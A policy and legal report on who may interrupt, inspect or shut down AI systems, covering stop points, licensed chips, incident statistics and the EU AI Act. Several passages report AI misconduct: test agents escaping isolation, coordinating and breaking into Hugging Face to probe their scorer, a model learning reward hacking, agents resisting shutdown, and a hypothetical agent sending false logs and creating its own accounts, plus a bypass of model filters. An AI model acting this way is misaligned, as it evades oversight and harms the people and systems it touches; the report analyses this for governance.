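# Rights to interrupt, inspect and terminate advanced AI systems: who holds them, and can they be waived or delegated?

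## What is a right to interrupt, inspect or terminate an AI system?

A right to interrupt, inspect or terminate an AI system is a legal entitlement to pause the system, examine it, or shut it down permanently. Its advocates are mainly concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and AI agents, which are models joined to software that lets them take actions such as running code or sending messages. Depending on the proposal, the right would belong to a regulator, a court, the business that uses the system, or anyone the system affects. In the most ambitious version, the right is non-waivable, so its holder cannot give it up by contract or consent. The decision to use it is also non-delegable, so the holder may not hand that decision to an AI system.

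### The parts of a deployed system

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to run its outpatient bookings. The agent reads the clinic lists, offers patients appointments, sends them text messages and orders transport from an outside company. It is built around a model, which consists of numbers learned in training, called weights. Anyone who holds the weights can copy them like any other file. The model only produces output. The agent software, which is ordinary code, feeds the clinic list to the model, reads the model's output and carries it out through the hospital's accounts.

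Three organisations are involved in this arrangement. The provider is the firm that developed the system and supplies it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, which means it uses the system in its own work. A cloud operator owns the data centre where the model runs, though a large technology company may be both provider and cloud operator.

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, bases a legal argument in *The Law of Stop* (2026) on the separation between a model and the software around it. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the email is sent only if a program with access to the account executes that request. Whoever controls the program's permissions can therefore stop the activity by revoking a password or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, relied on the same separation when he called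 for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI. According to Fakti's *Microsoft CEO Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ for AI* (2026), he wanted the controls outside the model so that a change in its behaviour would not lift the limits on its access. As Perez expressly states, such controls work only as long as the agent cannot alter or get around them.

Each organisation can stop something different. The hospital can take away the agent's access to the booking system. The provider can cut off the hospital, or withdraw the model from every customer. The cloud operator can disconnect a single chip or a whole data centre. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given level. It warns that broader interventions may do more collateral damage.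 For example, a cloud operator that powers down a data centre to stop one booking agent also stops everything else running there.

### Three acts with different effects

A clerk notices that the agent has been postponing cancer follow-ups by several weeks to fill gaps elsewhere in the calendar.

The mildest way to stop this is to interrupt the AI system, which means temporarily halting all or part of what it does, after which it may resume. The hospital could freeze the agent entirely, or remove only its permission to change bookings and let it keep answering questions about parking. Staff would go back to using the telephone, and if they found the fault, the agent could start again with its settings intact. The halt is reversible, but some of what the agent has already done is not. The texts have gone out, the transport company has accepted its orders, and someone has to go through the bookings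 one at a time. *AI's kill switch*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Gulf News, notes that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent to another system, and that halting further changes to customer records does not correct the earlier ones.

Inspection is access to a system, its records, or its developer's premises or staff to find out what the system does and how it is controlled. An inspector would want the log of changed bookings, the instructions that the hospital gave the agent, and the provider's test results, which the hospital probably does not have. The agent can keep running during an inspection, so there may be nothing to restore afterwards. However, disclosure cannot be undone once an inspector has read patients' files or a provider's trade secrets.

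Termination is a lasting end to a system's operation, whether or not its weights are deleted. A hospital that cancels its contract for a scheduling agent and wipes the agent's configuration has terminated that agent, even though the underlying model still serves other customers and the hospital could buy the service again next year. Deleting the weights is a far larger step. It prevents anyone from restoring that exact model from a file, but only if every copy is deleted, since anyone who still has a copy can run the model again.

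A demand to "shut it down" could mean pausing a booking office's AI system for a morning or destroying a model that was very expensive to train. It would be odd for a law to require the same evidence in both cases. The order of the acts also matters, because a hasty termination can destroy the logs an inspector needs to learn what went wrong.

### Four meanings of "right"

The American legal theorist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918) observed that lawyers use the word "right" for four different legal positions, each paired with a corresponding position held by someone else. Herstein (2023), in *Legal Rights*, calls this by far the most influential account of the form that rights take. Applied to the hospital, Hohfeld's account gives four possible meanings of "a right to shut down the AI".

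| The hospital has | Meaning | The provider has |
|---|---|---|
| A claim | The provider must stop the agent, and owes this to the hospital | A duty |
| A liberty (Hohfeld's word was "privilege") | The hospital may switch the agent off and does the provider no wrong by it | No claim that the hospital keep the agent running |
| A power | The hospital can give an order that puts the provider under a new duty to stop the agent | A liability: the hospital can change the provider's duties |
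| An immunity | The provider cannot remove the hospital's power | A disability: the provider lacks the legal ability to remove it |

A bare liberty gives less protection than it seems to because, as Herstein points out, one person's liberty to do something is compatible with another person's liberty to interfere. The hospital might be free to switch the agent off while the provider is free to sell a product with no usable switch. This is why legislators are interested in a capacity duty, a legal duty to build and keep the technical means of stopping a system. If the provider owes that duty to the hospital, the hospital has a claim to a working switch, which is separate from any authority to use it.

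Legal power also differs from practical ability. Perez recounts a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger, who had changed his display name to match the owner's, told it to. The stranger was able to stop the agent but had no authority to do so. A regulator may have full authority to order a stop without having access to any machine. "Stopping power" here means only the legal authority to carry out or order an interruption or termination.

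Ordinary legal rights usually combine several of these positions. Herstein's example is a creditor, who has a claim to payment, a liberty to collect the debt or leave it, a power to forgive it, and an immunity against other private parties cancelling it. Making the right non-waivable removes only the power to forgive. Waiving a right means exercising a power over it, so an unwaivable right is "a right over which its holder has no power" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rights*). Hohfeld calls this lack of power a disability.

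The immunity in the table's last row protects the hospital from other people, while non-waivability restricts the hospital itself, even when it wants to give up the right in exchange for a cheaper contract. A legislature could grant either without the other. Delegation differs from waiver because the hospital keeps its right and gives someone else the power to exercise it, as a homeowner does when appointing an agent to sell the house. A rule of non-delegability removes the hospital's ability to delegate that power.

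A landowner who promises never to sell to a particular buyer can still make a valid sale to him, but doing so breaks the promise. Similarly, the hospital might keep its power to stop the agent but promise the provider never to use it. If the hospital then stopped the agent, the stop would work, but the hospital would owe the provider damages. A ban on waiver wouldn't protect much if it left such promises enforceable.

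Philosophers disagree about whether an unwaivable right is a right at all. Will theorists hold that rights exist to give their holders control over other people's duties, so they consider an unwaivable right a contradiction. Interest theorists hold that rights exist to serve their holders' interests, so they can accept unwaivable rights, and their standard example is the right not to be enslaved. Neither theory easily explains the hospital's right. If the law forbids the hospital to waive it because patients would suffer, the interest at stake belongs to the patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about judges, since no interest of a judge's own could justify her power to send someone to prison for life. A hospital's or regulator's unwaivable power to stop an AI system looks more like the authority of an office than a personal entitlement, so it may be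 wrong to call it a right.

### Four questions for any stopping regime

Hohfeld's scheme identifies what kind of legal position someone has, but not when the holder may act or on whose word. Perez argues that any law of stopping must settle these matters too, and he divides them into four categories. Technical affordances cover what can be stopped, at which site, how quickly and with what collateral harm. Interruption authority covers who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the facts or evidence that must exist before anyone may use a stopping power. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop.

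Authority to stop a machine doesn't ensure that anyone will use it, however many people the law gives it to. Anyone present may press the red stop button on an escalator, the danger is visible, and no expertise is needed. But in February 2026, a man's clothing caught in the steps of an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders walked past him, nobody pressed the button for more than twenty minutes, and he died ten days later.

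All but the first of the questions can be in dispute at once with a frontier model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until it could restore access in stages. It plainly had the technical means to stop them. The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. On Perez's reading, the two sides disagreed about the trigger, about whether the authority to stop the models belonged to the company or the state, and most of all about who should have the last word on the models' safety.

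The hospital has a smaller version of the problem. The clerk who notices that cancer appointments are being delayed has no password to stop the agent. The IT department has the password but may see nothing wrong, because every booking is technically valid. The provider knows how the model tends to behave but has never met the patients. Giving "the hospital" a right to stop the agent doesn't settle who should decide to use it, so staff have to work that out while the agent is still running.

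### Where the "non-negotiable" demand comes from

Legislators first focused on the ability to stop an AI system. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to interrupt them through a "stop" button or something similar. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September.

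The language of 2026 is broader. Kyler (2026), in *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, an opinion article, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for human control of AI at a UN meeting in Geneva that summer. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles from March, calls human control "non-negotiable". It holds that people should have both the authority and the capacity to override AI systems, and that powerful systems must have mechanisms that let human operators shut them down promptly. Its signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, along with some 900 other people and 313 organisations.

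The campaign also published a poll of 1,004 likely US voters, in which 80% preferred humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated development, and 10% were unsure. The campaign's write-up for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* puts support for human control at 89% among Kamala Harris's voters and 73% among Trump's. But the question made respondents choose between two packages, one with an unattractive label, and a legislator can't tell from a preference for "humans in charge" which humans voters have in mind.

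Read as law, the principles are looser than the slogan. The off-switch principle creates a duty to give "human operators" the ability to shut a system down, but those operators may be employees of the company that profits from keeping it on. A separate principle calls for independent oversight with authority to prohibit and override, but only for highly autonomous systems whose controllability is not obvious. The text leans towards allowing delegation, since it says humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Taken literally, that would let a person hand over the decision to stop. A sensible reading is that control is non-negotiable only if people can always take the decision back, but the drafters did not write that down. Signatories may not have meant to settle such points, since in the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a copy of the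 same text, they agree with "the spirit" of the principles.

Heads of AI companies have used similar language for different things. In September, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark asked whether governments should require companies to have a kill switch that a third party can verify, according to Rai's *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder* (2026). In the terms above, that is a capacity duty with a right of inspection. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* (November 2026). This is closest to non-waivability because it limits what people may give away, but he stated it as a principle for all humanity, with no particular holder who could enforce it in court.

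## Can a running AI system be stopped, and who has done it so far?

Someone can usually stop part of a running AI system, but rarely all of it from one place. If the hospital decides to stop its booking agent, it or another organisation could act at any of six places. Perez lists them and notes that something carries on after a halt at any one of them.

| Where | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What it leaves running |
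|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The model produces nothing further | The agent software may still carry out instructions it already has |
| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent loses access to a tool, such as the booking system | The software may retry, use another tool or take another route |
| The server that runs the agent software | Deployer or cloud operator | The software stops | Someone can start it again elsewhere, and the model still serves its other users |
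| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The model stops answering requests | The agent software continues, with requests to its tools already issued |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | An operator cut off from the chips cannot compute on them | Chips already sold, since export controls govern buying a chip and not running it |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The equipment at that site goes dark | Anything running at another site; the logs may not survive |

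None of these halts recalls the texts and transport orders that the agent has already sent.

The hospital can start by revoking the agent's password to the booking system, which it can do without asking anybody. But the agent may still have an email account, and it could write to the clinics asking staff to move the appointments by hand. The hospital could then shut down the server that runs the agent software if it owns that server, but often it doesn't. As Perez points out, the agent software and the model ordinarily run on servers belonging to different firms, so a complete halt may need two or three companies to act together.

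Feldgoise and colleagues also count the network as a level of intervention, where an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. They argue that the right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block the criminal's address or access. If an agent has escaped a test environment without its operator noticing, stopping it may require several broader measures at once and much more coordination. Before ordering a stop, an official would have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

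Few organisations seem to be ready for these ordinary administrative questions. Kiteworks, a software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. The company had forecast 60%. As a software vendor, Kiteworks may have its own reasons for finding a gap, but even a considerably lower figure would not be reassuring.

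### Pulling the plug

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) make cutting the electricity the last of six escalating responses because it is the least precise and the most costly. They consider it a weak backstop even as a last resort.

Their ladder starts with someone noticing that something is wrong. Next, the developer or cloud provider disconnects the agent and revokes its passwords. If that fails, the developer shuts down the model, then the data-centre operator shuts down the building, then internet carriers cut its connections, and finally someone cuts the power. Each step can fail. The agent may hold passwords that nobody knows about, or copies may be running on machines the developer doesn't control. The data-centre operator may refuse or not respond, and a single overlooked network route is enough to keep the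 agent online.

They illustrate this with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence gives the original developer no operational control over the retrained model. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new accounts for itself while sending the firm false logs. By the time anyone notices, the developer can't shut it down and nobody has a full list of the passwords to revoke.

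Officials who wanted to cut the power would first have to find the building. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so it could be running at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. The site may also have backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. Backup generators need fuel, so a power cut would presumably work eventually, but an agent that is extorting money from hospitals can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

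The analysis also assumes that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself on other machines. The white paper concedes that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against an agent that can. An agent that resists being stopped, as some models have in laboratory tests, could also cause several of these failures at once.

### Chips that stop unless someone renews them

A stop signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown location, has no internet connection and sits behind physical shielding. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes chips that run only while they hold unspent permission, much as a train's brakes come on unless the driver keeps a pedal pressed.

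Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a single-use random number, which the chip's owner sends to whoever authorises the chip. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if the signature is genuine, adds to its allowance. Every operation uses one unit of that allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing the small but essential job it controls, such as sending data left or right, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

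Old licences can't be reused because each one matches a number that the block won't use again. Restarting the chip doesn't help either, because the allowance starts at zero. The secret key never leaves the authoriser, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds only a public key. Petrie mainly considers a secret, non-state project with about a billion dollars that is trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Its engineers would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits next to them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks on one chip would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

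This design exists only on paper, and it would be slow as an emergency stop. The authoriser stops a chip by declining to renew its licence, so the chip keeps running until its current allowance runs out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't halt legitimate users, but a refusal could then also take days to have any effect. That might be tolerable for a secret training run lasting months, but it is much too slow to stop a booking agent that is moving cancer appointments this morning. Because the licence covers the whole chip, refusing to renew it also stops everything else running there.

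Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips that depended on them. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key. He doesn't settle who should authorise chips, but suggests it might be a domestic regulator or the members of an international agreement. The proposal therefore still needs someone with the power to stop the chips, which they would do by refusing to sign a licence.

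*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant of licensing in which a chip whose licence has expired may run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), licensing could give governments or international bodies a "pause button", but regulation or a treaty would probably have to require manufacturers to include it. New chip designs could take years (The Indian Express, 2026), so the quickest route may be firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) estimated that existing chips with common security features could support licensing within a year. He later proposed the hardware version because a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat firmware at a single point.

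### Published weights

A provider can shut down a model from its own servers only if the model runs there, and some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the leading US models were closed in mid-2026, so their developers could cut users off, while the leading Chinese models could be downloaded and hosted anywhere. Users had downloaded one Chinese model family, Alibaba's Qwen, more than a billion times.

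Nobody can recall those files, and taking down the download page doesn't affect copies already made. A promise to delete a copy is also hard to check. Perez notes that an outsider can't readily confirm that a model is gone, and that a copy may be hard to recognise after further training.

Published weights make it easier for operators to stop their own systems. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines controls the model, the agent software and the servers, so it can shut down its agent without asking a provider or a cloud company. But once the weights are published, no one can stop the model everywhere. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that to stop someone else's local copy remotely, an authority would need a way into the device that the user hasn't disabled. Licensed chips would partly solve this problem, because they would halt whatever model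 they were running. Chips already in circulation would not be affected, unless the firmware version worked on them.

### What happened in 1,213 incidents

Perez has also tried to count how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI, which held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He set aside 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions for the remaining 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system (if anything did), and whether a stop would have been feasible.

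He fixed the questions before coding began. He registered the rules for settling disagreements after both models had finished and he had reviewed their disagreements on 200 incidents, but before he applied the rules to the whole set.

He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80%, there was no stop at all. The other 241 divide as follows:

- a company or other private institution withdrew or suspended the system in 76
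- a government agency ordered the stop in 58
- a court ordered it in 41
- a platform or cloud provider cut the system off in 34
- a technical cutoff inside the system worked in real time in 32

The built-in kill switch was thus the rarest kind of stop.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had one available and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop could have existed but didn't, for lack of legal authority in 506 cases and of technology in 126. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of the legal gap. Critics documented its errors and racial skew and defendants challenged it, but neither the courts that heard the challenges nor anyone else halted it. For the technical gap, Perez cites a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a white lorry trailer in 2016 because its cameras couldn't distinguish the trailer from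 a bright sky. No authority could have ordered a stop in time, and the technology to detect the trailer didn't exist yet.

The balance reverses as systems become more autonomous.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Share with a stop | Stop absent for want of legal authority | Stop absent for want of technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-agentic | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
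| Agentic | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule, so it does not establish that the main thing missing is a law on stopping AI. Perez classified harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps because he judged that the missing elements were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. In his coding instructions, he also noted that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. He accepts that a reader who gives this obstacle more weight would move many of these cases into the technical column. He recorded the choice between legal and technical only after resolving the two models' disagreements, so we don't know how often they agreed on it.

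The agentic figures are also weak evidence about software agents, which accounted for only six of the 30 technical gaps. Vehicles accounted for 15 and robots for eight. The missing means of stopping a car is often a sensor that would have detected the danger. A hospital with a misbehaving booking agent lacks something else, perhaps a way to halt the agent's pending instructions, but six cases are too few to establish what. The classification of systems by autonomy was also among the less reliable parts of the coding.

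The "possible" category also seems generous, since none of the 1,213 incidents was classified as impossible to stop even in principle. The two models agreed on feasibility in only 60% of incidents. Adjusted for chance, their agreement scores 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, though such scores understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, he changed the classification of five.

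It is sometimes hard to see why one case counts as a stop and another doesn't. The coding rules exclude withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, so a shopping mall that docked its security robots days after one hit a child is coded as "no stop". But Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, counts as a stop.

The database skews the result because it collects things that went wrong, so a stop that quietly prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. The finding that most harmful systems kept running probably holds for publicly reported incidents, and Perez decided close cases against his own argument, except in the rule on generated content. But half the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the agents of 2026. Two events in the summer of 2026 are more informative.

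### June 2026: one letter, two models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. The public version had automatic filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Someone then found a way round the filters. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, a policy podcast, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Trump administration about the problem on the Thursday. But its host called the cause of what followed "still sort of unclear".

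The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter gave no specifics about the security concern. An Axios headline that Perez cites put the time allowed at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day and left its other models running. The next day, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter.

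The order was an export control. The letter, which officials never published, required a licence before Anthropic could make the models available to any foreign person. The order could apply even to foreign nationals working in Anthropic's own offices, because US export rules can treat giving them access to controlled technology inside the country as an export.

Access returned in stages. According to National Law Review, a second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and on 1 July it made Fable 5 available worldwide again. In July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved US institutions.

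This stop was about as technically simple as one can be, because one company controlled the servers and had not shared the weights, so it could withdraw the models within hours. The same letter would have achieved very little if Anthropic had published the weights. But the stop went much further than the order required, since Americans lost access along with foreign users. A developer could satisfy a simple duty to build an off switch and still be unable to carry out a narrow order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) recommends that other developers consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

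### July 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion

In July, an organisation stopped a group of AI agents that it did not operate, without knowing who did. Perez reconstructs the incident from accounts by the companies involved and an outside investigation. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity abilities with some safeguards reduced. The test involved about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and reached the open internet. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that runs a site where developers share AI models and data.

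Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own test four days later and announced this on 21 July. Early accounts described a single system that had strayed from its task. The full scale became clear on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report and investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published their own. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their automated scorer worked.

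Because Hugging Face was defending its own computers, it needed no special right to stop an AI system, but it could only shut the intruders out. Stopping the agents themselves was up to OpenAI, which had the technical means at several of the six places but didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. An official with full authority to order a shutdown that week wouldn't have known whom to call. Another off switch wouldn't have helped until someone knew to use it, but better monitoring inside OpenAI might have led it to stop the agents days earlier.

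The incident also revealed another place where a halt is possible. Perez observes that someone could have cut the channel the agents used to communicate. That might have broken up the group while leaving each agent running.

### The companies' own pauses

AI companies have also interrupted their own work on models they had not yet released. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back part of the training of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, after finding that the model had learned reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In April, Anthropic froze some of the simulated tasks it uses to train models.

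OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that its model Astra had reached the highest risk level for cybersecurity in its own safety policy. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but development continued, as Perez notes. In June, OpenAI had also delayed the release of another model, GPT-5.6, under protest, at the government's request. The government's leverage came from voluntary agreements.

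A company can pause its own training more easily than anyone else, since it controls the machines and can save its progress before it stops. It also decides what triggers a pause, how much the pause covers, when training restarts and whether to tell anyone. Anthropic first disclosed its February rollback and its April freeze on 31 August.

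## What powers to stop AI systems are already in force?

Some governments can already order a company to stop an AI system, but the best-known provision, the "stop" button requirement in the EU's AI Act, does not apply until December 2027. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven included any kind of binding stopping requirement. Four of those seven suspend a service or cancel a licence without halting the underlying system.

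### The EU AI Act, article by article

Suppose the hospital with the booking agent is in the EU. The Act's strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used in employment, education and access to essential services. A booking agent isn't clearly high-risk, but one that decides which cancer patients a clinic sees first might be, so we'll assume it is.

| Article | Who acts | Trigger | What it reaches | Applies from |
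|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | The overseer whom the deployer appoints, using a stop that the provider must build | The overseer's own judgement | The running system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26(5) | The deployer | Reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk | The deployer's own use | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 20(1) | The provider | Reason to think that the system breaches the Act | The system wherever the provider has supplied it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
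| 79 | The national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale | A finding that a system presents a risk and breaches the Act | Sale and, through recall, use | August 2026 |
| 82 | The same authority | A finding that a high-risk system obeys the Act but still presents a risk | Whatever is needed to remove the risk | August 2026, on paper |
| 83 | The same authority | Formal faults that persist, such as missing technical documents | Sale and, through recall, use | August 2026, on paper |
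| 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | The Commission considers the measure "necessary and appropriate" | A general-purpose model on the EU market | August 2026 |

Article 14 requires the provider to design the agent so that a person at the hospital can bring it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state. Perez points out that what counts as safe for an agent depends on where the halt takes place and what remains afterwards. If the hospital stops the model while forty rescheduling requests are waiting in the agent software, it is unclear whether the agent has halted safely.

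The clerk's discovery about cancer follow-ups would probably require the hospital, under Article 26(5), to suspend its use of the agent and inform the authority, along with the provider or distributor. But the duty covers only risks that arise when the hospital follows the provider's instructions, and the hospital has no independent means of looking for such risks. Suspension also affects only this hospital, so others can keep using the agent until they notice the problem or the provider acts.

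The provider has wider reach because it can disable the agent everywhere. But Article 20(1) applies when the Act has been breached, so the provider may not have to disable an agent that meets every technical requirement and still fills the calendar in a harmful way.

Perez also objects that the duty to act can pass to the company less able to stop the system. If a contractor puts its own name on the agent and sells it to hospitals, the contractor becomes the system's legal provider. The firm that built the system is then no longer its provider, even though it may still run the model. That firm must give the contractor information and reasonable technical access, but these duties mainly concern certifying the product.

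He also finds that the Act sets the order in which these parties must notify each other, but not the order in which they must act. The Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. The provider must report a serious incident to the authority within fifteen days, or within ten if someone has died and two for the most serious disruptions of infrastructure.

### What the 2026 amendment postponed

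The Act was due to apply in general from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus, came into force and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the Omnibus from a larger package and fast-tracked it to beat the August deadline. The recitals attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervisory arrangements.

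According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates have until 2 August 2028. The delay covers Articles 14, 20 and 26, so Perez's statement that the Act "requires" high-risk systems to have a stop describes a future duty.

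The high-risk rules will not apply to the hospital's agent if it is on the market before December 2027 and its design never changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

Perez says Articles 82 and 83 apply from 2 August 2026. The text supports him, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. The authorities' powers are in Chapter IX, so the general date in Article 113, reproduced in the *EU AI Act*, still applies to them. But Articles 82 and 83 both concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among the ones postponed. The amended transitional rules also exempt operators of high-risk systems already on the market, except from the Act's outright bans. National authorities therefore seem to have two powers that they can't yet use.

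Article 79 isn't limited to high-risk systems, so authorities can already use it in some cases. They could apply it to a system that presents a risk and breaks one of the bans in force since February 2025 or, from 2 December 2026, one of the new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. They probably couldn't use it yet against a booking agent that regularly makes scheduling mistakes.

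### Can an EU authority stop a running system?

Perez reads the Act as leaving the operational stop to private actors and giving no public authority the power to invoke the built-in stop. Taken literally, this is correct, because an official has no right to press the hospital's stop button or to order that the agent halt in a safe state.

But an official can get much the same result by ordering a recall. Under Article 3(16) of the Act, a recall includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. This wording comes from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An authority that orders a recall under Article 79 can therefore require the provider to disable an agent that a hospital is already using. The provider might well do this with the stop function that Article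 14 required it to build.

Perez acknowledges in a footnote that the definition of recall extends these powers to systems in operation, but his table of the forty instruments limits the EU's public power to "market availability". The footnote is the better account, because the Act has a separate term, withdrawal, for keeping a system in the supply chain off the market, and recall would add little if it left installed systems running.

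Even so, recall is poorly suited to emergencies. The authority must first evaluate the system and find a breach. It then sets a deadline, which can be short but can't exceed fifteen working days. If the operator does too little, the authority must impose provisional measures, but the operator still holds the passwords. The Act also doesn't provide for restarting a recalled system, so recall suits a lasting shutdown better than a temporary pause.

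If a member state restricts an AI system for violating the EU AI Act and the European Commission finds the measure justified, every other member state must restrict that system too. If a system complies with the Act but is still dangerous, the Commission can only approve or reject the national measure and propose others.

Recall also applies only to systems that a provider has made available to deployers, so it doesn't cover an agent that a company keeps in-house. The Act as a whole excludes research and testing before release, except for trials in real-world conditions. To the extent that OpenAI had not yet released the models behind the Hugging Face intrusion, an EU authority would probably have had no power under this Act over the test that led to it, even if it had known about the test.

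### The Commission's powers over models

Many of the most capable agents come from the companies that trained the models inside them. Through the Omnibus, the European Union made the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, solely responsible for supervising the providers of such systems, with exceptions such as products under EU safety law and systems used in the courts. Where it is responsible, the AI Office has all the powers of a national market surveillance authority, so it too can order a recall, but it must first notify the authority of the country concerned. If the hospital had bought its agent from the company that trained the model, the AI Office would issue the order to disable it.

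Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). Although this is called a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers to reduce the risk in other ways, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, a year after model providers' duties began to apply.

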